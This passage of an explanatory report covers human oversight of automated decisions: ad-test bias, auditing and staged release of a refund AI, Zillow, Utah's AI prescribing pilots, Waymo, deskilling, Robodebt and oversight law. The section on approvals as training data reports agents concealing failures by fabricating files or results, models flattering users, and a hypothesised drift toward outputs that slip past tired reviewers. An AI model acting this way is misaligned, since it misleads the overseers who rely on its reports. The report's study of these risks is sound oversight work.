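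It can reverse the result. Suppose a landscaping firm tests an ad about beautiful gardens against one about saving water:

| | Garden ad | Water ad |
|---|---|---|
| Response from keen gardeners | 10% | 9% |
| Response from everyone else | 2% | 1% |
| Keen gardeners' share of the audience | 20% | 80% |
| Overall response | 3.6% | 7.4% |

The garden ad does better with both kinds of people, but the water ad looks twice as good because the platform showed it mostly to gardeners. The firm sees only the overall figures, so it might choose the water ad for its billboards, which everyone passes, even though the garden ad would do better there.

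Braun and Schwartz tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram, most of them to recruit staff for the City of Detroit, and found that different ads reached different audiences. Women made up 47.4% of the people who saw ads for patrol officers, which pictured a man in the foreground, 52.2% of those who saw ads for a domestic violence unit, and 57.0% of those who saw a public service ad about school attendance. These gaps are modest, and an advertiser could correct for gender. But platforms also choose audiences using information that advertisers never see.

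Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, had access to much more of that information. Four of the five researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. They compared audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on dozens of characteristics and found that 22% of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, their threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 tests that compared people eligible to see an ad with a control group from which the platform withheld it, only 0.16% of the differences exceeded that threshold.

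They argue that the platform does this on purpose and that it is useful. An advertiser deciding which campaign to run on Facebook next month wants to know how each will perform with the audience Facebook would choose for it. That is a fair defence for that decision, but it doesn't help an advertiser who wants to use the winning message elsewhere. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) found the problem serious enough among academic researchers to write guidance on reporting such studies in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*.

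Adding a control group for each ad shows what that ad achieved with its own audience. But Braun and Schwartz point out that comparing the ads is still unfair because their audiences differ. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance when advertisers gave both ads identical goals, audiences, budgets, bids and placements, but only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest conditions. They found 17 more over two years and ran one themselves. This evidence is encouraging but limited, and they don't claim that the method removes the problem entirely.

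Anyone who reports such a test to a manager should therefore say which decision it can support. The test can show that the water ad did better on Facebook without showing that customers care more about water than beauty, but the second claim is more likely to end up in a strategy.

### When approvals become training data

Developers often train models on people's reactions to their output, so a reviewer's approval can affect how the system behaves later. Mitchell and colleagues propose that this could make human review steadily worse. Tired reviewers approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work, training leads the agent to produce more such plans, which give reviewers less reason to stop and think. An agent might also learn which failures reviewers tend to miss.

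This loop is a hypothesis; Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and didn't train a model to test it. They cite related findings that people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, and that agents sometimes concealed failures by fabricating files or results. Those findings make the loop plausible but don't show that careless approvals cause such behaviour.

Even if the full loop never develops, the refund desk has reason to be cautious about training the AI on decisions that clerks accepted. In the earlier example, clerks accepted 910 of the AI's decisions, and a recheck suggested that about 91 of them were wrong. If the shop uses all 910 as examples of correct decisions, about one in ten will teach the AI to repeat an error that looked convincing enough to get past a clerk.

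The shop can avoid this by training only on decisions that an auditor has checked independently. If that leaves too few examples, the shop can compare approvals with audit results for each kind of request and leave out the kinds where clerks miss the most errors. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw logs of what it did, and checking whether its style becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire.

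### Zillow Offers

Slow feedback can be very expensive when a company keeps making new decisions while it waits. Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and sold homes. It used algorithms to help forecast prices, but it couldn't be sure it had paid the right price for a home until the home sold.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On November 2, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for every home it bought in the quarter, because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to buy.

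National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that Zillow had stopped signing new purchase contracts in October. It had presumably committed to those homes earlier. In the third quarter, it was buying about 745 homes a week. If a home takes 16 weeks to resell, a company buying at that pace will have bought nearly 12,000 more by the time the first one sells at a loss.

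Sales figures were a poor warning of trouble at Zillow Offers. Its revenue over the first nine months of 2021 was 88% higher than a year earlier, but the division that contained it lost $539 million before tax.

Zillow also had to work out what had gone wrong. In October it attributed the pause to a backlog of renovations and limited capacity. In November its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected. Both explanations could be true, since a home waiting for a builder is exposed to price changes for longer. But the two problems needed different responses. Hiring more builders would have cleared the backlog without improving the forecasts, allowing Zillow to buy more homes at the wrong price.

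A business like this can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose half of a company's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, then of every 80 homes it buys, it overpays for 60 and underpays for 20. On average, it overpays by $10,000 a home. It also never learns what it could have sold the homes for when owners refused its offers, which is another case of selective labels.

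Kahneman and Klein list stable conditions among the requirements for replacing human judgement with an algorithm, and the housing market of 2021 was unstable. But Zillow didn't disclose in its announcement how much freedom staff had to correct the forecasts, so we can't tell from this case whether more human discretion would have saved the business. Employees who doubted a price would have had to wait just as long to find out whether they were right.

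Two precautions would have worked faster than waiting for sales. Independent valuers could have priced a random sample of homes before purchase. A hard limit on unsold homes would have forced the company to slow down until it had results from those it already owned.

### A weekly report for the refund desk

The refund desk can find errors that nobody complained about, and estimate its true error rate, by carefully checking a random audit sample of its decisions. The sample has to include decisions that nobody questioned. Rereading the file the AI used would probably lead to the same mistake, so the auditor needs evidence that the AI didn't have. To check a refund that the AI granted, the auditor might open the returned parcel or ask the carrier for the delivery photograph.

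Suppose an auditor checks 400 of the AI's decisions, recorded before any clerk changed them, and finds 12 errors. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 5.2%, or roughly 160 to 520 errors a week. The interval is wide, but it excludes the dashboard's 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding 12 or more errors would be less than one in a hundred million.

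The auditor should report grants and refusals separately. The AI grants 8,100 requests a week and refuses 1,900, so a typical sample of 400 contains 324 grants and 76 refusals. If eight of the errors are among the grants, the estimate for the week is 8 ÷ 324 × 8,100 = 200 wrongly granted refunds. The same calculation for the four wrong refusals gives 100. The weekly report could begin like this:

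| | Best estimate for the week | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Justified complaints | 30 | Exact count |
| Wrongly granted refunds | 200 | 90 to 390 |
| Wrongly refused refunds | 100 | 30 to 250 |
| Cost of all errors | $15,000 | $8,000 to $26,000 |

Below these figures, the report should group the errors by cause, identify the rule behind each group, and name the manager who must respond and the deadline. It should also list changes still being tested. The manager doesn't need all 12 case files, but one or two from each group would help show how the rule fails.

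Some cases will remain unresolved. If the auditor confirms 12 errors among the 400 cases and can't resolve another 20, the sample contains between 12 and 32 errors, or 3% to 8%. The report should give that range, because counting unresolved cases as correct would repeat the dashboard's mistake on a smaller scale.

If a careful check costs $10, auditing 400 decisions every week would cost $4,000. The desk could instead check 100 a week for $1,000 and report the latest four weeks together. It would learn about a sudden problem more slowly, and after a policy change it would need to restart the four-week count to avoid mixing results from before and after.

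Suppose the audits show that half of the wrongly granted refunds went to customers who falsely claimed their box was empty. The desk gets 500 empty-box claims a week and wrongly grants 100 of them. The manager wants the AI to check the parcel's shipping weight first, hoping to halve the errors.

To test the idea, the desk can apply the new check to a random half of these claims and audit some from each half. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%, it needs to audit about 200 claims from each half, which costs $4,000. A general audit of all kinds of requests is good for finding a problem but needs too large a sample to test most solutions. Here, the same improvement would lower the overall error rate only from 3% to 2.5%, and the desk would need to audit about 17,000 decisions from each half to detect it.

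If the check works, it saves 50 × $50 = $2,500 a week, which covers the cost of the test in under two weeks. The auditor must also count the honest claims that the AI refuses in each half, because some parcels will have the wrong weight on record. If the check turns away 50 more honest customers a week, it cancels the saving.

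## Widening and narrowing the system's authority

The refund desk's AI decides 10,000 requests a week, but the shop had no reason to trust it with all of them on the first day. The shop could give the AI very little authority at first and add more as evidence comes in. Google did this with its cooling system, first vetting the system's recommendations and later letting it change the settings. The shop also needs to decide in advance what evidence would lead it to reduce the AI's authority.

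### Four stages of release

A cautious release has four stages. In the first, called shadow mode, the system runs on real cases and the organisation records its choices without letting them take effect. Next, a person approves every choice before it takes effect. Then the system acts alone and a person reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, people review only a sample.

| Stage | What should open the next stage | What should send the system back |
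|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | An auditor finds that its choices are about as good as the staff's | Nothing has taken effect, so staff fix the fault and run it again |
| Approval of every case | Its proposals contain few errors, and reviewers catch most planted errors | A kind of error that never appeared in shadow mode |
| Review of every case afterwards | Few errors took effect, and staff reversed those in time | A serious error, or one that staff couldn't reverse |
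| Sampling | No further stage | More errors in the sample, a new model, or a new kind of case |

Shadow mode can't harm a customer, but its results need some care to interpret. Suppose the AI and the clerks disagree on 60 of 1,000 requests. If the shop treats the clerks as correct, the AI has made 60 errors. An auditor might find that the clerks were wrong in 25 of those cases, which leaves 35 AI errors. The auditor should also check some cases where both agreed, because they may have made the same mistake. Shadow mode also can't show how customers would have reacted to decisions they never received.

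In the approval stage, anchoring can make the AI look better than it is. Reviewing decisions afterwards adds a different risk, because a wrong decision stands until someone reads it, which could take seven days if reviews are weekly. The refund desk can therefore use this stage sooner for refusals, which it can reverse, than for large payments, which it rarely gets back.

### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers check n cases and find no errors. The true error rate probably isn't zero, since a system that makes one mistake in 1,000 cases will usually get through 100 cases without any. The rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the reviewers' result.

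If the system makes errors at a rate p and the cases are independent, the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 clean cases the bound is about 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases.

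The true error rate may be far below the bound. The bound means only that a system with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean run. The refund AI, which gets 3% of requests wrong, would get through 100 without an error about once in 21 attempts.

One error raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two errors raise it to 6.3. An organisation that wants a bound of 0.1% and finds one error therefore needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000.

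### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is trying a staged release in medicine. Under a one-year pilot announced in October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can write a patient's first prescription for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot covers only adults and topical treatments, and excludes severe acne. The AI can choose only from treatment pathways that the company approved beforehand.

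*Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026) gives Nolla's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology gives a different timetable, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

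If physicians found nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3%. Finding no errors for all 500 patients would put it below 0.6%. To reach 0.1%, physicians would have to review about 2,500 more cases without finding an error. If they reviewed 10% of prescriptions, the AI would issue 25,000 in the meantime.

In the pilot, however, Nolla can move up a stage if it has 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The agreement target allows five disagreements in 100 cases, which is consistent with a long-run disagreement rate as high as 10%. An AI with a long-run disagreement rate of 8% would have about an 18% chance of meeting the agreement target.

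The ban on serious adverse events is strict, but the state can learn little from it about rare ones. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, the state would still have a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. The mild treatments and the short list of options probably protect patients more than the record of the first 500 can.

Whether an AI meets an agreement target can depend on whose reviews are counted. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. The AI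 would miss a 95% target like Nolla's before the second review but meet it afterward, so the state should choose which agreement rate to use before it sees the results.

Physicians can also agree with an AI's mistake because both lack the same facts. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that a pharmacy record may omit recent laboratory results, blood pressure trends and new diagnoses such as kidney disease. A physician who checks a renewal against that record alone could approve a drug that the patient's kidneys can no longer handle.

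Doctronic planned to have physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If the reviews found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after both. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state in April 2026 to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot was still in its first phase when the five-month results came out in May.

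Nolla can't skip a stage by itself. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company and two state agencies to sign any change to the plan. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

### What a clean record leaves out

The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, they find errors at half the true rate, so the upper bound on the true rate doubles. After a hundred cases with no errors found, the bound is then 6% instead of 3%. In general, the bound is 3 ÷ (n × d), where n is the number of cases and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch.

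It also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Suppose the refund AI handles 3,000 requests in November without an error, and 1% of them are gift returns. The overall bound is 0.1%, but for gift returns it is 3 ÷ 30, or 10%. If gift returns rise to a third of all requests in January, the November record provides very little evidence about most of the new risk. Cases that share a cause also count for less, so 50 correct decisions about parcels from one delayed lorry are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50.

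A new model weakens the evidence even if the cases stay the same, because the old record comes from a different system. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that every bank agent have a document stating what it may do, the evidence for that, and which changes invalidate the evidence. Those changes include a new kind of work, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, and a change of model that could alter the behaviour the bank tested. As a stricter option, they suggest that the approval expire after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence.

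Rare, severe errors are the hardest to rule out by counting. Suppose one refund decision in 10,000 exposes a customer's payment details and costs the shop $100,000. Such errors add an average of $10 per request, while the ordinary 3% error rate adds only $1.50. Yet the AI would have a 74% chance of handling 3,000 requests without making one. The shop should prevent these errors with hard limits, such as denying the AI access to payment details, because it can't wait for enough cases to measure them. Hsu and colleagues similarly want any failure of a critical safety test to block approval, however good the agent's average score.

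### Earned autonomy in principle and practice

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and other international experts, includes a companion report on managing AI agents, which recommends that autonomy be "earned rather than granted by default". It advises developers to use records of an agent's performance to decide when to relax approvals, and organisations that deploy agents to set conditions for restricting autonomy as well as expanding it.

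The companion report also warns that an agent that stores information between sessions may gradually stop behaving as it did when someone approved it. It therefore recommends monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports. It describes an Amazon Web Services scheme that detects security problems and automatically reduces the agent's autonomy in response.

There is much less evidence that organisations follow this advice. Bengio and colleagues conclude that governance lags behind how organisations grant and adjust autonomy. Hsu and colleagues report that banks have no shared standard for describing what an agent may do, how independently it may act, and what contains it. Many banks struggle to identify which agents they are running. But BNY, an American bank where 20,000 employees are building agents, has a dedicated process for approving agents for release.

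Individual users often give an agent more authority without testing it first, as many Claude Code users did when they got tired of its permission prompts, so an agent can gain authority even if its error rate hasn't changed.

A company's settings may also overstate how closely people supervise an agent. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by its approval log. If people take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them, the agent counts as working under human approval. If they accept everything immediately, it belongs a tier higher, with agents that handle whole tasks and ask for help only when they need it. The proposal is still a working draft, but a bank could already apply the test to its logs.

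### Waymo's freeway pause

A system with a good overall record can still need its authority reduced. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

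Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The pause is compatible with the crash record because freeway closures make up a tiny share of 270 million miles, and the cars could handle every one of them badly without much effect on the average. The crash figures are a reason to let the cars keep driving in general, but they don't show that the cars can recognise a closed freeway. Waymo withdrew the cars' authority only on freeways, where the problem had appeared, and they continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

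If Waymo's safety advantage also holds on freeways, even a narrow pause raises the risk of injury for passengers who switch to human drivers. Waymo and its regulators therefore have reason to agree on a specific test for ending it. Another million ordinary freeway miles would provide little evidence of how the cars handle closures. If the cars instead handled 300 varied closures correctly on a test track or in a realistic simulator, the rule of three would put their failure rate in such conditions below 1%.

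### When people lose practice

An organisation can take authority back only if its staff can still do the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) raised the possibility that even experienced professionals lose skill quickly. It covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. It included only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

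Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Because the study was observational, something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose so much skill in three months.

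The examinations that did use the AI give some support to these doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% they had achieved alone. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. But a large enough loss of skill could produce the same figures.

A later experiment randomly assigned programmers to work with or without an AI assistant, and measured how well they learned a new skill rather than whether they lost an old one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers used an unfamiliar programming library. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. This experiment is stronger evidence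 that relying on AI can stop people from learning a skill than the Polish study is that experts lose one.

Regular practice without the system is the obvious precaution, but the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the AI after its introduction. If their skill really fell, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it. But their results may have worsened because of workload instead, in which case there is no reason in the study to think they needed more practice.

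Practice is more likely to preserve familiarity with ordinary cases and the tools for handling them. It won't prepare people for rare emergencies unless someone stages them. Organisations also need to measure skill across a whole team, because one person may handle too few cases to reveal a decline. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% probability would require about 820 examinations in each period, while the average doctor in the study did about 42 in the first three months.

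### Promotion and rollback at the refund desk

The refund desk can set a separate stage for each kind of request, such as missing parcels or damaged goods. It can let the AI act first once the desk has good evidence that the error rate is below 4.4%, the point at which reviews start to save more than they cost. The desk shouldn't require an error-free record, because an AI that is wrong 3% of the time can still be worth using.

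An audit that finds 12 errors in 400 decisions isn't quite enough to justify ending full approval. The estimated error rate is 3%, but the 95% upper bound is about 4.8%. With 21 errors in 700 decisions, the estimate is the same and the bound falls to about 4.3%. At $10 a check, the larger audit costs $7,000. Having people review only the 1,000 riskiest requests costs the shop $12,600 a week less than having them approve all 10,000, so the audit pays for itself if it ends full approval a week earlier.

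| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| From shadow mode to approval of every case | In 500 audited requests, the AI makes no more errors than the clerks |
| From approval to review afterwards | In 700 audited proposals, the upper bound on the error rate is below 4.4% |
| From review afterwards to risk-based review and a random audit | The error rate stays below 4.4% for four weeks, and clerks reverse wrong refusals within a day |
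| Back to approval | A weekly audit of 100 decisions finds eight or more errors |
| Back to shadow mode | The shop changes the model, gives it a new tool or rewrites the policy |
| Complete stop | The AI reaches a daily cap or pays someone other than the customer |

A kind of request that comes up only 20 times a week would take 35 weeks to reach 700 cases. The desk can keep approving those requests by hand for $40 a week.

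The limit of eight errors balances false alarms against delay. If the AI's error rate stays at 3%, the weekly audit will reach eight errors in only about 1% of weeks. If the rate jumps to 10%, the first audit has a 79% chance of catching it. Each audit has only a 25% chance of catching a rise to 6%, so finding it would take about four weeks on average. The desk could find it sooner with larger audits, but they take more work.

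When the limit is reached, the auditor groups the errors by kind of request, and the desk returns the worst kinds to its clerks for approval. It can't return everything, because the clerks can review only about 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 requests that arrive each week. If the AI fails on every kind at once, the shop must hire temporary staff or make customers wait, and it should decide which in advance.

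Any clerk should be able to move a kind of request back a stage immediately, but only the returns manager should be able to move one forward, and only after reading the audit. Moving forward needs more care because a mistake can affect thousands of customers before the next audit, whereas a mistaken move back wastes some review time.

To keep the clerks in practice, the desk can have them decide the 100 requests in the weekly audit without seeing the AI's answers. The auditor has to establish the right answers anyway, so the desk also learns how often the clerks are right without help. If each decision takes $4 of a clerk's time, the practice costs $400 a week.

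## Automated decisions about people and the law on human involvement

When the refund desk's AI gets worse, the shop can send refund requests back to clerks and pay the customers it wronged. Harm is much harder to undo when a government automates accusations and debts, because the government can seize people's wages before anyone checks the decision. Michigan and Australia both ran such systems in the 2010s and took years to correct the errors.

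### Michigan's fraud findings

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to process claims. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that when the state rechecked some of these cases, 93% of those rechecked were wrong.

The missing step was a decision by someone who had looked into the case. Since August 2015, trained staff have investigated every suspected fraud and made the finding themselves, contacting the claimant or the employer if they need more information. For example, if an employer's records show a payment in a week when the claimant reported no work, the two records alone don't show whether the money was undeclared wages or holiday pay from a job that had already ended, but a phone call can settle it.

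The errors stayed hidden partly because so many people never appealed. WKAR (2017) reports that the state later reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people hadn't appealed a fraud penalty, and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. Anyone who took the lack of an appeal as agreement would have counted all 62,000 findings as correct. The two reviews covered different sets of cases, so neither percentage is the error rate for the whole system.

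The agency's rising income was also misleading, because in a budget it looks like successful enforcement. According to Michigan Public, penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

The state finished the larger review in August 2017, two years after it stopped the automated findings, and announced $20.8 million in refunds. It had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before. Most of the wrongly accused were owed no refund, at least early on, though they had still lived with a fraud finding against them. In May, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 13% of reversed cases had a refund due, and explained that in many cases the agency had never collected the penalty.

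### Australia's Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the department took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

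Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December. She then stops work, claims a benefit, and truthfully reports no income for the next 13 fortnights. The department averages her earnings over the 26 fortnights of the tax year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the department will bill her for A$6,500 that she doesn't owe.

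Peter Whiteford analysed income averaging for the royal commission into robodebt. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, he explains that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. Many people who don't work standard full-time hours don't have stable earnings, and the assumption is a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

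Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme moved that work to people on benefits, who had to explain discrepancies that were sometimes years old. When they didn't, it used the average. Requiring an official to approve each debt would not have been enough, because the software did the division correctly and an official who checked the sums would have approved the student's false debt. To stop it, the official needed payslips or the authority to drop any debt not supported by them.

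The royal commission found that the proposal for the scheme that Cabinet approved didn't disclose the use of income averaging or mention any legal obstacle to it, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reports that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but that the government continued it until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that a tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging in those years. Each ruling settled one person's debt, and the department kept averaging everyone else's income. The refund desk would make the same mistake if it refunded each customer who complained about locker deliveries but never reviewed the locker rule.

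Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that by the end of the scheme, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The government repaid money it had collected and paid compensation after a class action. In 2023, the commission made 57 recommendations, including a body to monitor automated decisions by government agencies, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

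### A caseworker in every case

Polish job centres kept staff involved when they used software to sort unemployed people into three groups from 2014 to 2019. According to GISWatch, frontline staff interviewed each person at a computer, the software scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the final calculation decided the person's group and what help they could apply for.

About a third of unemployed people went into the group that supposedly lacked "employment potential". According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, this shut them out of most employment programmes, and they couldn't appeal against the classification. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be put in this group.

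A member of staff took part in every case, but that doesn't show who made the decision. HIIG, a German research institute, concludes that how automated the system was depended mainly on how people used it. When a caseworker copies the computer's answer into the file without questioning it, the software has made the decision. The scoring rules also stayed secret until a court ruled on them, so applicants who wanted to object couldn't tell which of their answers had counted against them.

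In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. But an office can think profiling is useless and still accept its results, especially if disagreeing takes extra work.

The number of times staff change the computer's answer is a poor test of their review unless it is compared with the number of answers that were wrong. Suppose caseworkers change 10 of 1,000 classifications. If an independent check finds that 100 were wrong, the caseworkers corrected at most a tenth of the errors, and their review was mostly nominal. If only 10 were wrong and the caseworkers changed exactly those, their review caught every error.

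Polish law named the three groups and the help each could get, but the method for assigning people to them existed only in the software. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. That objection would have applied even if caseworkers had checked every score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace the gaps between the law and the algorithm to decisions that officials made out of public view while developing the algorithm.

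### What the law asks of the human

Four sets of rules now deal directly with the person's role:

| Law | The person's role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent staff must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | In force, but these duties don't apply until December 2, 2027 at the earliest |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects needs a legal exception | Applies; the EU has not adopted proposed changes |
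| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A decision without meaningful human involvement needs safeguards | Applies since February 5, 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | A decision without a qualified reviewer triggers notice, opt-out and access rights | Existing users must comply by January 1, 2027 |

The EU AI Act classifies certain uses of AI in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement as high-risk. *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the developer, to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias.

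Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system (the deployer) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and report the risk.

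Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, since the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most hidden defects despite a warning. The provider and the deployer share responsibility for the bias, because the provider designs the screen and the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer must clear in a given time.

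These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. A week earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the act lists in Annex III, including those in hiring and education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover.

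Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the high-risk rules apply to a system already in use on the starting date only if someone later makes significant changes to its design. A company that installs hiring software in November 2027 and makes no such changes could therefore keep using it without ever complying with Articles 14 and 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

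### When a reviewer takes a decision outside the rules

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

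Because the rule covers decisions made "solely" by automated means, a company could seemingly avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The weight the person gives the score therefore matters, but the court didn't set an exact limit.

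In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the proposal as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the change to the article's structure. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The next day, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that talks still had to wait for the European Parliament to agree on its own position. Until the institutions adopt a final text, Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling stand.

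The UK has already made a similar change through its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about the automated decision, let them contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

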